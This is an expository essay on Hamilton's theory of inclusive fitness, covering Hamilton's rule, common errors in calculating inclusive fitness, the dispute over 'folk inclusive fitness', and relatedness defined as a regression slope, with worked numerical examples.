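# Inclusive fitness as the quantity organisms are selected to maximize

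## Altruism, fitness and Hamilton's rule

Inclusive fitness measures an organism's reproductive success by its effects on relatives as well as on itself. W. D. Hamilton introduced the concept in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). He concluded that, in species that fit his model, selection will usually shape behaviour until each animal or plant "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Most biologists who study animal behaviour have worked from that conclusion for decades, though theorists have disputed it for almost as long.

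### The vocabulary of selection

A gene is a stretch of inherited DNA, and many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles. Most animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one of the two at random to each offspring. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in the population. A population of 1,000 diploid animals has 2,000 copies of a given gene, so if 200 of them are allele A, the frequency of A is 10 per cent.

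Fitness, in the simplest sense, is the expected number of offspring an individual leaves. Hamilton insisted on counting adult offspring, so a bird that raises four chicks to maturity does better than one that lays twenty eggs and loses them all. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in fitness and the alleles they carry account for part of the difference. Suppose an allele A makes up 10 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population. If carriers of A leave more offspring on average than other animals do, A will make up more than 10 per cent of the copies in the next generation, and if the advantage persists, A can spread through the whole population.

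Biologists often speak of a gene "for" some behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, this means that the gene makes the behaviour more likely to some degree, and the environment can also have a large influence.

### The puzzle of altruism

Many animals sometimes behave in ways that do not increase their own survival and reproduction, which would be unexpected if selection worked only through an individual's own offspring. A vervet monkey that sees a predator gives an alarm call, which warns the group but draws attention to the caller. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed that night. Biologists class such behaviour as altruism because it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another individual's. The definition does not require intention, and some of the best examples come from insects.

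The sterile worker is the extreme case of altruism. Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) describes a honey bee that collects pollen and turns it into royal jelly for her mother's larvae. She will have no offspring of her own, so her personal fitness is zero and she cannot directly pass on any allele that inclines her to live this way.

A simple game shows why we would expect natural selection to eliminate altruism. Suppose animals meet in pairs and each is either altruistic or selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these illustrative payoffs in units of fitness: two altruists get 11 each, two selfish animals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish animal gets 20 and the altruist gets 0. An animal does better by being selfish whether its partner is altruistic (20 against 11) or selfish (5 against 0). If pairs form at random, selfish animals therefore leave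 more offspring on average, whatever the proportions of the two types, and they become more common each generation until no altruists remain. This happens even though animals in a population of altruists would get 11 each, compared with 5 each in a selfish population.

A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists receives their help without helping in return, so it outbreeds them. Many mid-twentieth-century biologists overlooked this. They assumed that selection would produce whatever was good for the group or the species, and so saw no need to explain alarm calls any further. Groups of altruists may well outlast groups of selfish animals, but individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups do, and a consensus formed in the 1960s that selection between groups would seldom be strong enough to preserve altruism.

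Darwin was puzzled by how worker insects that leave no descendants could have come to differ so much in body and instinct from the fertile males and females. In the passage of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that Darwin Online reproduces, he names the neuters as the "one special difficulty" that had at first seemed fatal to his theory, but he deals with sterility itself in a few lines as a "preliminary difficulty". Selection could produce it, he argues, if the community profited from having some members that worked and did not breed. Readers sometimes credit him with the modern puzzle about sterility, but it became a deep problem only once biologists asked what an individual, or a gene, could gain by it.

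### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton began with parental care, a form of sacrifice that nobody found puzzling. A parent that gives food and effort to its young may shorten its own life, yet an allele for such care can spread because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying it. Full siblings are as closely related as parent and child. Any one copy of a gene in an animal came from one of its parents, and that parent passed the same copy to any given full sibling with probability one-half. Helping a sibling can therefore spread an allele in the same way as helping a child.

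It remains to weigh the help against its price. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a social behaviour when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the actor and b the benefit to the recipient, both in numbers of offspring, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness needs a careful statistical definition, but for full siblings in an ordinary diploid species it comes to one-half, and the rule then requires b to be more than twice c.

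Counting copies of the allele explains the factor of two. Suppose a rare allele makes its carrier give up c offspring so that a full sibling can have b more. Each lost offspring would have inherited the allele with probability one-half, so the behaviour removes c/2 copies on average. The sibling carries the allele with probability one-half and, if it does, passes it to each extra offspring with probability one-half, so the behaviour adds b/4 copies on average. The allele therefore spreads when b/4 > c/2, or b > 2c. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can have three more, an average of half a copy is lost and three-quarters of a copy is gained, so the allele spreads. If the sister has only 1.5 more on average, the gain is three-eighths of a copy, which is less than the half lost, so the allele becomes rarer.

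Hamilton wrote the condition as a ratio, in which the recipient's gain divided by the altruist's loss must exceed 1/r. He illustrated it memorably with model organisms whose genes strictly determine their behaviour. None of them would die for any single other individual, but all of them would die to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

The same inequality also limits selfishness. When an animal takes food from its brother, the cost is negative because the animal gains, and the benefit is negative because the brother loses. Selection then favors the theft only if the thief gains at least half of what the brother loses. Popular accounts tend to leave out this part of the theory, though Hamilton gave it a paragraph of its own.

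Altruism can evolve under Hamilton's rule even if animals don't know who their relatives are. Where the young settle near their birthplace, neighbours tend to be kin, so an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives. Cuckoos exploit a similar habit when they lay in the nests of birds that feed whatever hatches there. Gardner (2015), in *Hamilton's Rule*, complains that the belief that selection through relatives needs kin recognition is "strangely entrenched" in the literature, although Hamilton had ruled it out in his first short paper.

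A sterile termite worker's labour increases the number of her siblings. Because termites are diploid, each full sibling is as likely to carry her allele as a child would be, so one additional full sibling makes up for one child forgone. Hamilton's rule does not require two additional siblings for each child forgone because her mother and father both gain the extra offspring, and each parent is related to her by one-half. If a worker can add more siblings in a large, defended nest than the number of young she could raise alone, an allele for staying and working can spread even though workers never breed.

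Hamilton's hypothesis about ants, bees and wasps became the part of his theory best known to non-biologists. In these insects females have two sets of chromosomes and males only one, so a female's relatedness to a full sister is three-quarters, against one-half to her own daughter. That seemed to explain why sterile workers had evolved so many times in this one group. But her relatedness to a brother is only one-quarter, so in a colony that rears both sexes equally, her average relatedness to her siblings is one-half. Gardner judges the hypothesis largely discredited and a "red herring", but Hamilton's rule does not depend on it.

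### Four things under one name

Textbooks and research papers often use "kin selection", "Hamilton's rule" and "inclusive fitness" interchangeably, and Rubin notes that critics have used objections to one against another. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) separates the three, and it helps to distinguish a fourth as well.

Kin selection is the process of natural selection in which interactions between genetic relatives affect the direction of change. It occurs in nature regardless of the mathematics used to describe it. The biologist John Maynard Smith coined the term in 1964. Birch points out that even the sharpest critics of Hamilton's theory accept that kin selection occurs.

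Hamilton's rule is a condition that determines whether selection will make a trait more or less common in a population. Inclusive fitness, by contrast, is a quantity that belongs to an individual organism. It is roughly the organism's own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from its particular neighbours, plus its effects on their reproduction weighted by relatedness.

The claim that organisms behave as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness is much stronger than Hamilton's rule. Biologists use the rule to compare an allele with its rivals and predict which way their frequencies will change. The maximization claim is that nothing else an animal could have done would have given it higher inclusive fitness. One can accept kin selection, Hamilton's rule and the concept of inclusive fitness, and still doubt that selection leads animals to maximize it.

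Hamilton's proof concerned the average inclusive fitness of a population. He showed, within his model, that this average always increases when individuals confer benefits on one another. Where they do harm, he could show only that each generation's change is in the direction of a higher average, and he allowed that it might overshoot the maximum and leave the average lower. His claim about what an individual "appears" to be attempting was an interpretation of these results, which the proof did not establish. In the sequel, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he offered his general principle, that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to relationship, as an "unrigorous statement".

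The words "appears" and "seem" also matter because an animal can behave as if it were maximizing inclusive fitness without calculating anything or wanting to have relatives. A bee does so if she acts as a maximizer in her position would, whatever mechanism produces her behaviour.

### The 1964 papers and their readers

Hamilton had started working on the problem as an undergraduate at Cambridge in the late 1950s, in reaction to the "good of the species" explanations he met there. The biographical entry *Hamilton, William Donald* on Encyclopedia.com traces his approach to R. A. Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), which none of his teachers had assigned. Fisher had argued that selection tends to increase mean fitness, which offered a link between changing gene frequencies and the appearance of design in organisms. His result did not cover social behaviour, so Hamilton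 wanted a quantity that would play the same role as mean fitness when animals affect one another's reproduction.

Hamilton had trouble finding a supervisor because some potential advisers disliked the mathematics and others disliked the subject, which hinted at human evolution and even eugenics. John Hajnal, a demographer at the London School of Economics, and Cedric Smith, a geneticist at University College London, eventually supervised his doctorate. Smith kept a small library on rational choice theory, which economists use to study how an agent should choose among options with different costs and benefits. Hamilton took an interest in it, so the practice of treating animals as if they make choices comes from economics as well as genetics.

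Hamilton's long mathematical paper was slow to reach print. The referee for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, who turned out to be Maynard Smith, asked him to split it in two. While it was in review, Hamilton sent a short summary to *Nature*, whose editors rejected it at once and suggested a psychological or sociological journal. *The American Naturalist* published the summary in 1963, a year before the two long papers appeared. Few people read any of the three papers at first. Citations began to rise steeply only around 1974, near the time that E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) brought the theory to a wide audience. The name "Hamilton's rule" dates from a 1977 paper by Eric Charnov.

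Behavioural ecologists adopted the maximization claim largely because they could use it. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain that fieldworkers can observe an animal's behaviour but rarely know which genes are involved. If they assume that an animal values each of a relative's offspring at r times one of its own, they can predict how much food a cub should leave for its sibling and then test the prediction. They need estimates of the costs and benefits and a family tree, but no gene frequencies. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, add that inclusive fitness suits this approach because it consists of effects that the individual itself causes, and so in principle controls. A working assumption like this can yield useful predictions long before anyone has proved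 it.

Defenders of the idea that organisms are selected to maximize inclusive fitness acknowledge its limits. Levin and Grafen concede to critics that inclusive fitness is hard even to define in a fully general model, and their case depends on certain conditions, chiefly that the effects of different individuals on one animal's offspring add up. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, argue against a rival candidate for the quantity being maximized, but they call the idea that organisms look designed to maximize fitness an "incredibly useful approximation". An approximation can be excellent in some cases and worthless in others. Does selection lead organisms to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness, and if so, in what sense of "maximize" and under what conditions?

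## Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness and the errors made in calculating it

Biologists need to calculate inclusive fitness to test whether animals act as if they were maximizing it, but they have often calculated it wrongly. Hamilton's 1964 verbal definition starts with the number of adult offspring an individual actually produces. This number is "first stripped and then augmented in a certain way". Stripping removes the effects of other individuals' behaviour by subtracting offspring that exist only because a neighbour helped and adding back offspring lost through a neighbour's harm. Augmenting adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness, which is one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin.

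Suppose a bird raised five young to maturity, two of which survived only because her sister helped feed them. She also helped her sister raise three more young than the sister would have raised alone, and as a result raised one fewer of her own. Stripping removes the two young that survived because of her sister's help, which leaves three. Augmenting adds half of the three extra young in her sister's nest, so her inclusive fitness is 4.5. If she had not helped, but her sister had still helped her, she would have raised six young. Stripping the same two leaves four, with nothing to add. Helping therefore raised her inclusive fitness by one-half, which agrees with Hamilton's rule, since rb - c = (1/2 × 3) - 1 = 1/2.

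Hamilton multiplied by relatedness because only part of any help changes the frequency of the helper's alleles. If the bird's help gives her full sister four extra offspring, half of the effect goes to copies of her own genes that the two sisters inherited from the same parents. The other half goes to genes that are no different, on average, from those of the population at large. This second half, which Hamilton called the diluting effect, makes the population bigger without making any allele more or less common.

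### What the 1964 model proved

The diluting effect also explains why Hamilton could guarantee that mean inclusive fitness rises when animals help one another, but not when they harm one another. In simplified notation, his equation for the change in an allele's frequency over one generation is

Δp = p(R_A - R) / (R + S)

where p is the frequency of allele A, R_A is the average inclusive fitness of individuals that carry A (counting those with two copies twice), R is the average for the whole population, and S is the average diluting effect. An allele becomes more common whenever its carriers have above-average inclusive fitness. The size of S affects how fast this happens and has no influence on the direction.

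When S is zero, this is the standard equation for a population without social behaviour, and mathematicians had already proved that mean fitness never falls in that case. If individuals benefit one another, S is positive, so allele frequencies change in the same direction but in smaller steps, and mean inclusive fitness still rises. If individuals harm one another, S can be negative. The steps are then larger, and one may overshoot the peak far enough to lower mean inclusive fitness.

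The proof assumes that animals mate at random and reproduce once, at the end of a fixed period. Hamilton discussed further restrictions in a section on the model's "artificialities". Selection has to be slow, because the ordinary coefficients of relationship are only approximately right for a gene under selection. The model excludes new mutations, because a mutation may have arisen in a parent's reproductive cells too late for a sibling to share it. Each effect also has to be the same size whatever the recipient's genotype or condition. Hamilton thought this reasonable for gifts and perhaps for some stealthy thefts, but doubtful where animals fight over a limited resource and divide it according to their strength. The definition also requires that the different effects on an individual's offspring can be added together, which Allen (2013) singles out as its crucial assumption.

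Hamilton defined inclusive fitness for an individual, but he noted that his equations dealt with "certain averages", the mean inclusive fitnesses of genotypes. He still thought the individual version was useful. In the second 1964 paper, he added that "perhaps we should not feel entirely confident" about generalizing the principle until someone had worked out a more comprehensive argument, with inclusive fitness more widely defined. Most of the later trouble over calculation comes from people trying to apply a quantity he had worked out for alleles to a whole animal.

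### Counting too many offspring

The crudest mistake is to add up all the offspring of an animal's relatives, weighted by relatedness, whether or not the animal had anything to do with them. If the helpful bird's sister raised seven young in all, this method counts 3.5 for the bird, when only 1.5 is due to her help. A bird with many fertile siblings would score highly even if she had never met them. Levin and Grafen call the result the "simple-weighted sum" and stress that it is not inclusive fitness.

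Counting the offspring a bird's sister would have had anyway cannot change which of the bird's options comes out best, because those offspring add the same amount to the total for every option. It can mislead when we compare different birds, since a difference in the number of their relatives can outweigh any difference in their behaviour.

Counting help twice, once when an animal gives it and again when the animal receives it, is harder to spot and has caused more confusion. Suppose a rare allele makes its carriers help their full siblings, at a cost of c = 1 offspring to the helper and a total benefit of b = 1.5 to the siblings. A carrier loses one offspring. Its help is worth half of 1.5, or 0.75, to its inclusive fitness. The correct sum is therefore

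b/2 - c = 0.75 - 1 = -0.25

and selection removes the allele. But a carrier's siblings often carry the allele too. On average it receives 0.75 of an offspring in help from them, and it is tempting to include these young because they are, after all, its own. The sum then becomes

b/2 + b/2 - c = b - c = 0.5

and the allele appears to spread.

Counting the carriers' own offspring shows which answer is right. Each carrier gives up one offspring and gets back 0.75 on average through its siblings' help, so carriers leave an average of 0.25 fewer offspring than other individuals. The double count in effect treats every full sibling as a clone, so it gives b > c as the condition for selection to favor altruism, which is correct for identical twins.

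The error is easy to make with cooperative breeders, species in which some individuals help to rear others' young. In some of these species, a young bird puts off breeding to help its family. Later it may have its own nest, with helpers who are likely to carry the same alleles. A biologist could count the help it then receives among the advantages of having been a helper. Wild and West point out that these later benefits are real but result from what other birds do, so they belong in those birds' inclusive fitness. Crediting them to the original helper as well overestimates the advantage of cooperative breeding, and population-genetic models confirm this.

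The error spread through some of the field's best-known books. Wild and West trace it to the definition in E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*. In a short 1982 paper in *Nature*, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen described "a common misdefinition of inclusive fitness", which adds an animal's effects on relatives to its offspring count without first removing the effects of others on that count. He returned to the subject in 1984. A footnote in Skyrms (2002), *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, cites both papers for the names of those who had made the error. Richard Dawkins complained in the same period that the method allowed children to be counted repeatedly, "as though they had many existences".

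The mistake persisted in teaching after Grafen's correction. In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2019) cite textbooks from 2005 and 2016 among the works that still define inclusive fitness without any stripping. Unusually, they conclude that the textbooks were right and that theorists should change their definition.

### Removing too many offspring

Fromhage and Jennions came to this view because stripping can give absurd answers if one takes Hamilton's words literally. He wrote that it should leave the fitness an individual would have "if not exposed to any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment. Some animals cannot reproduce at all without others, so stripping would leave them with no fitness.

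The paper's main example is a species in which breeding takes exactly two individuals, one to breed and one to help. The first member of each pair chooses a role, and the second has to take the other. A successful pair produces two offspring. If the first animal breeds, it has two offspring, but neither would exist without the helper, so stripping out the effects of help removes both and leaves its inclusive fitness at zero. If it helps, it is credited with its partner's two offspring times relatedness, or 2r. For full siblings, that makes one for helping and zero for breeding. If animals maximized this quantity, we would expect them to compete for the helper's role, even though breeders pass on more copies of their genes. This puzzle, known as Creel's paradox, predates the paper.

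Wild and West describe a later paper by Fromhage and colleagues that extends the argument to termites. The queen of a higher termite species lays eggs but depends entirely on her workers. If all her offspring are credited to the workers, her inclusive fitness is zero and selection should never favour becoming a queen. In a thought experiment from the same paper, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane sees two of his children drowning and must choose which to save. He raised one without help and the other with it. Under full stripping, he should save the first, though it is hard to see why past help should matter to his choice.

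Wild and West agree that these conclusions are absurd but deny that inclusive fitness leads to them. In their view Hamilton meant biologists to strip only those social effects that are peculiar to an individual's own surroundings. The social conditions that every member of the population meets on average should stay in, because they affect everyone alike: "when it rains everyone gets wet". What has to come out is the extra help that an unusually helpful animal tends to get because its relatives carry the same unusual alleles. Their formula is

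inclusive fitness = average reproductive success + (rb - c) × deviation

where the deviation is how much more of the behaviour the individual shows than the average member of the population. An animal that behaves exactly like the average has the average number of offspring as its inclusive fitness, including any that it owes to the usual amount of help.

This formula resolves the breeder-helper problem. Suppose the first member of a pair becomes slightly more likely to help than normal. For each unit increase in that probability, it loses two offspring and its partner gains two. The effect on its inclusive fitness is -2 + 2r, which is negative unless the two are clones, so the first animal should breed and leave the helping to its partner. For Haldane's children, the effects are +r and -r, which cancel, so he has no reason to prefer either.

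For the termites, Wild and West compare a queen with a single worker and ask what each would gain or lose by exchanging roles. If the helped queen produces 1,000 offspring and the two are related by one-half, the queen would lose 1,000 offspring of her own and gain credit for half of the worker's 1,000, a net loss of 500. The worker would gain 500, so being the queen is better. Wild and West extrapolate to colonies of more than a million workers and estimate that a worker's inclusive fitness is less than 0.0001 per cent of the queen's.

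This refutes the claim that selection could never favour queens. It does less to explain why workers work, because by the same figures every worker would be better off as queen. But a worker can rarely take the queen's place. Her realistic alternative is to leave and try to breed alone, which the two-termite model does not cover. Wild and West call the model deliberately simple and expect the real division of labour to have evolved in small steps.

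Hamilton's text is less clear than Wild and West suggest. He wrote of removing effects due to "the individual's social environment", and Wild and West emphasize the word "individual's", but he also wrote "all components" and "any of the harms or benefits". Fromhage and Jennions were not alone in reading him literally. Birch, who is sympathetic to inclusive fitness, explains the definition by saying that the larvae a social insect queen produces should be credited to the workers who rear them.

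Wild and West have a stronger argument when they appeal to how biologists have used the concept. In models of sex allocation, the division of a parent's resources between sons and daughters, for example, the value of an extra son depends on how many other males he will compete with for mates. A modeller who stripped out the sons of all the other mothers could not calculate that value. Researchers have kept this competition in their inclusive fitness models for decades and have made accurate predictions with them.

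The narrower reading was also in print before the dispute over termites. In Levin and Grafen's definition, the baseline leaves out only those social interactions "in the performance of which there is genetic variability". Birch gives the literal account but recommends a marginal version, in which the baseline includes everything that a mutant shares with the normal type. Wild and West's definition is therefore a reasonable reconstruction of what theorists had been doing, not something invented to get out of a difficulty, though a newcomer would struggle to get it from Hamilton's paragraph.

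### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions's alternative, "folk inclusive fitness", counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, and adds its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. The bird in the earlier example would score 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 instead of 4.5. In the breeder-helper pair, the breeder scores 2 and the helper 2r, so breeding scores higher without any adjustment for the population average.

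Grafen had called this sum a misdefinition, as Fromhage and Jennions knew. They defend it with an argument about which evolutionary changes last. An allele can sometimes spread while harming the rest of the genome, for example by getting into more than half of a male's sperm while reducing the number he makes. Selection then favours alleles elsewhere in the genome that suppress it, because it reduces how often they are copied. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this to a "parliament of genes" that combines against members who harm the rest. Fromhage and Jennions argue that the traits that survive over long periods should be those that help most of the genome to get copied.

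To measure this, they imagine a "reference gene", a rare allele that the individual carries, that parents pass on in the ordinary way, and that has a visible effect in few or none of its carriers. Whatever helps the individual's other genes to spread also helps this allele, so counting its copies measures how well the individual spreads its whole genome. In a diploid species, each of the individual's own offspring adds half a copy on average, and each extra offspring it helps a relative to produce adds r/2. The total is proportional to folk inclusive fitness.

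Fromhage and Jennions then argue by contradiction. Suppose a population is stable, so that no new mutant can spread in it, but its members could raise their folk inclusive fitness by behaving differently. Sooner or later a mutation will arise that causes the better behaviour in a small fraction of its carriers. By definition, that behaviour produces more copies of a rare and seldom expressed allele, so the mutation spreads, which contradicts the assumption that the population is stable. Fromhage and Jennions call this a logical proof that needs no formal mathematics. It assumes that suitable mutations eventually arise for every feasible behaviour. They accept that an allele that lowers folk inclusive fitness can spread for a time when the effects of two animals' help do not simply add.

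Wild and West object that we can say natural selection maximizes a quantity only if the individual fully controls it and selection favours the alleles that increase it. They think folk inclusive fitness meets neither condition. It includes offspring that result from relatives' choices, and it contains the double count, so with b = 1.5 and c = 1 it goes up among carriers of an allele that selection is removing. They find the same inflation when they apply the folk measure to a model of young animals leaving their birthplace.

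On the question of control, Fromhage and Jennions argue that when a result requires two things, an animal that controls one of them still affects the result. A breeder turns a helper's food into offspring only if it puts resources into its own eggs, so it has some influence over all the young it produces. They compare this to testing a fertilizer. Rain also affects how tall the plants grow, but experimenters don't redefine height to exclude the effect of rain; they grow treated and untreated plants in the same weather and compare them.

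This seems right, because a choice can make a total larger or smaller without having exclusive control over it. But it doesn't fix the double counting, so Fromhage and Jennions need a further step.

### The counterfactual correction

Their remedy is to compare an individual's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that individual had not performed the behaviour. The comparison holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, including the help they give that individual.

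Take the sibling example again and suppose that every animal would have two offspring if nobody helped. A carrier of the rare helping allele pays 1, receives 0.75 on average from its siblings, and earns 0.75 for the help it gives:

2 - 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5

This is above two, which is why the double count predicts that the allele will spread. Now prevent this one carrier from helping. It saves the cost and loses the credit, but its siblings still help it:

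2 + 0.75 = 2.75

Helping therefore lowers its folk inclusive fitness by 0.25, so we again get the correct answer. The 0.75 the animal receives is in both totals, so it cancels.

Wild and West do not dispute the arithmetic, but they object that it is needlessly indirect. The folk measure includes benefits that should not be counted, and the correction removes them, leaving the inclusive fitness effect that Hamilton's method gives directly. In their words, "we have gained nothing by working with folk inclusive fitness". They add that nobody has shown that the correction always gives the right effect, and that Fromhage and Jennions themselves suggest it will not.

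The two sides also disagree about whether the double count matters when few carriers express an allele. Fromhage and Jennions say it becomes negligible, because an animal that performs the behaviour will almost never meet a relative that is also performing it. Wild and West reply that an allele can be rare in the population but common among neighbours, and that the help an animal receives is no smaller than the help it gives.

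Wild and West seem to be averaging over different animals from Fromhage and Jennions. Suppose that one carrier in a hundred expresses the helping allele, with costs and benefits as before. The sibling of an animal that helps has a one-in-two-hundred chance of both carrying and expressing the allele, so the helper can expect only 0.0075 of an offspring in return, against a credit of 0.75 for the help it gives. The double count is trivial for that animal, as Fromhage and Jennions say. But if we average over all carriers, most of whom do nothing, the cost is 0.01, and the credits for help given and help received are 0.0075 each. The total is a gain of 0.005, when the true figure is a loss of 0.0025. The folk measure, averaged in this way, gets the direction of selection wrong however rarely carriers express the allele, which supports Wild and West's point. A biologist who uses it has to compare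 what one animal does with what the same animal might have done.

Used with that care, the folk measure and the standard one identify the same behaviour as best whenever the effects of different individuals are additive. An animal's behaviour then cannot change the help it receives, so subtracting that help from every option does not change which is best. Fromhage and Jennions acknowledge this. The measures can give different answers when the value of help depends on what the recipient does, as it does in the breeder-helper pair.

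Theorists still disagree about whether inclusive fitness should be a total that belongs to a whole organism. Suppose an animal has ten offspring and, through several different behaviours, causes its full siblings to have four more. Its folk inclusive fitness is 10 + (½ × 4) = 12. Fromhage and Jennions argue that the standard approach gives no such total unless effects are additive, because what must be subtracted differs from one behaviour to the next. They say that theorists who avoid this problem by calculating the effect of a single trait are no longer describing a property of the organism. The same objection could be made to Wild and West's formula, in which an animal's score depends on how far it departs from the average in one trait.

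The charge matters for describing what whole organisms look designed to do. It matters much less for predicting behaviour, which requires only the differences between options. Fromhage and Jennions see "little reason" to measure folk inclusive fitness in absolute terms. They advise fieldworkers to change one animal's behaviour without manipulating its social partners, then compare the reproduction of that animal and its relatives with that of untreated animals and their relatives in matching social surroundings. Where fitness effects are additive, a supporter of Hamilton's original measure could run the same experiment and would draw the same conclusion.

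## Relatedness as a statistical regression

The examples so far have weighted an animal's effects on its relatives by pedigree relatedness, a fraction such as one-half or one-eighth that comes from the family tree. If we pick one copy of a gene in the actor, pedigree relatedness is the chance that the relative carries a copy descended from the same ancestral copy. Geneticists call two such copies "identical by descent".

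A parent passes any given gene copy to a child with probability one-half, so we can find pedigree relatedness by counting the steps of inheritance between two animals. A parent and child are one step apart, so their relatedness is 1/2. Half-siblings are two steps apart through their shared parent, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Full siblings are connected this way through both parents, which gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. First cousins are four steps apart through each of two shared grandparents, which gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

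To define relatedness by descent, a biologist has to choose some past generation and treat its members as unrelated. If that generation is far enough back, every pair of living organisms has a relatedness of one, because all life has a common ancestor. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, attributes this "paradox of inbreeding" to Seger and concludes that descent cannot be the fundamental definition of relatedness. According to Grafen, Hamilton had already recognized in 1963 that relatedness was a regression coefficient, and defined it that way in 1970.

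### Covariance and slope

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, use it in a model where asexual organisms meet in pairs and each is either altruistic or selfish. Suppose altruists score 1 and selfish organisms score 0. For each organism, we subtract the population average from its score and from its partner's score, then multiply the two results. The covariance is the average of these products. It is positive if altruists tend to meet altruists and zero if pairs form at random.

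Variance is the same calculation with the organism's own score used twice, so it measures how much organisms differ from one another. Covariance divided by variance is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a partner's score from an organism's own score. This slope is relatedness:

r = Cov(partner's genotype, own genotype) / Var(own genotype)

Suppose half the population is altruistic, and altruists score 1 while selfish organisms score 0. An altruist's partner is altruistic with probability 0.75, and a selfish organism's partner is altruistic with probability 0.25. The average score is 0.5, so every organism is 0.5 above or below it. Multiplying an organism's deviation from the average by its partner's gives +0.25 for the three-quarters of organisms whose partner is their own type, and -0.25 for the other quarter. The covariance between partners' scores is therefore (0.75 × 0.25)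 - (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.125. The variance is 0.25, so relatedness is r = 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5.

When there are only two types, the slope is just a difference between two probabilities:

r = Pr(partner is an altruist, given that the actor is) - Pr(partner is an altruist, given that the actor is not)

In the example, this is 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5, which is the altruists' advantage in receiving help. An altruist expects to gain 0.75b - c from an encounter and a selfish organism expects 0.25b, so altruists do better when 0.5b > c, which is Hamilton's rule. If b = 3, c = 1 and every organism starts with a fitness of 1, altruists average 2.25 offspring and selfish organisms 1.75. The altruists' share of the population rises from 50 to 56.25 per cent in one generation. Here b and c are fixed payoffs, though some later versions of the rule make them regression coefficients as well.

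The regression slope matches the relatedness, r, calculated from the family tree when selection is weak and mating is random. A fraction r of a relative's genes match the actor's through common descent, and the rest are like a random draw from the population. Suppose each animal has one copy of a gene, r is 0.5, and 1 per cent of the population carries a certain allele. A carrier's relative has the allele with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505, and a non-carrier's relative has it with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The slope is the difference between these probabilities, 0.5, and it would be the same if the allele were common.

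### Washburn's objection

In 1978 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected that all members of a species share more than 99 per cent of their genes, so if sharing genes favours altruism, animals should be altruistic to every other member of their species.

The answer is that relatedness measures similarity above the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) gives the formula

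r = (Q - Q̄) / (1 - Q̄)

where Q is the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of a gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. Suppose random members match with probability 0.99. Full siblings match with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.99) = 0.995, so their relatedness is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. For two random members it is zero, however similar they are.

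Richard Dawkins answered Washburn by imagining a population in which everyone helps everyone, until a mutant allele makes its carriers help only close kin. Their help goes disproportionately to other carriers, while the original altruists help carriers and non-carriers alike. The mutant allele therefore spreads, and universal altruism disappears even though every animal had been helping others that were almost genetically identical to it.

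### Negative relatedness and spite

If relatedness is measured from the population average, it can also be negative. Grafen gives a version of the slope for cases where only some animals act, or where help goes to particular recipients:

r = (recipients' average - population average) / (actors' average - population average)

Each average is the allele's frequency in that group, with more weight given to animals involved in larger effects. If the allele has a frequency of 20 per cent in the population, 60 per cent among actors and 40 per cent among recipients, r is 0.5. If its frequency among recipients is instead 10 per cent, r is -0.25.

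Spite is behaviour that harms the recipient at a cost to the actor, so b is negative and c is positive. Hamilton's rule then requires r to be negative, so the victims must carry the actor's allele less often than average. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, give the example of the red fire ant. Workers with one allele of the gene Gp-9 can smell whether a prospective queen carries the same allele, and they decapitate queens that don't.

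In Gardner and West's model of such behaviour, carriers harm only non-carriers. If p is the frequency of carriers, the formula gives r = -p/(1 - p). When 20 per cent of individuals are carriers, r is -0.25, and the harm must be more than four times the cost for selection to favour the behaviour. At 80 per cent, r is -4, and the harm need only exceed a quarter of the cost. It is therefore hard for such an allele to spread when it is rare, but easier as it becomes more common.

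Some theorists thought that animals in very small populations might evolve to harm others indiscriminately. The population average includes the actor, which is identical to itself, so the other members must be slightly less related to the actor than average. In a well-mixed population of N animals, relatedness to a random other member is -1/(N - 1), or -0.1 when N is 11. Indiscriminate harm was one explanation for "super-territories", which are larger than their owners need.

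In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that such behaviour is selfish. Harming one animal leaves more resources for the others, including the actor's own offspring, whose share is larger in a smaller population. Patel and colleagues count this share as a benefit to the actor, and measure the actor's relatedness to its victims against its relatedness to the other animals that benefit. If the actor chooses victims at random, the two are equal and r is zero, so true spite requires the actor to pick out less related victims.

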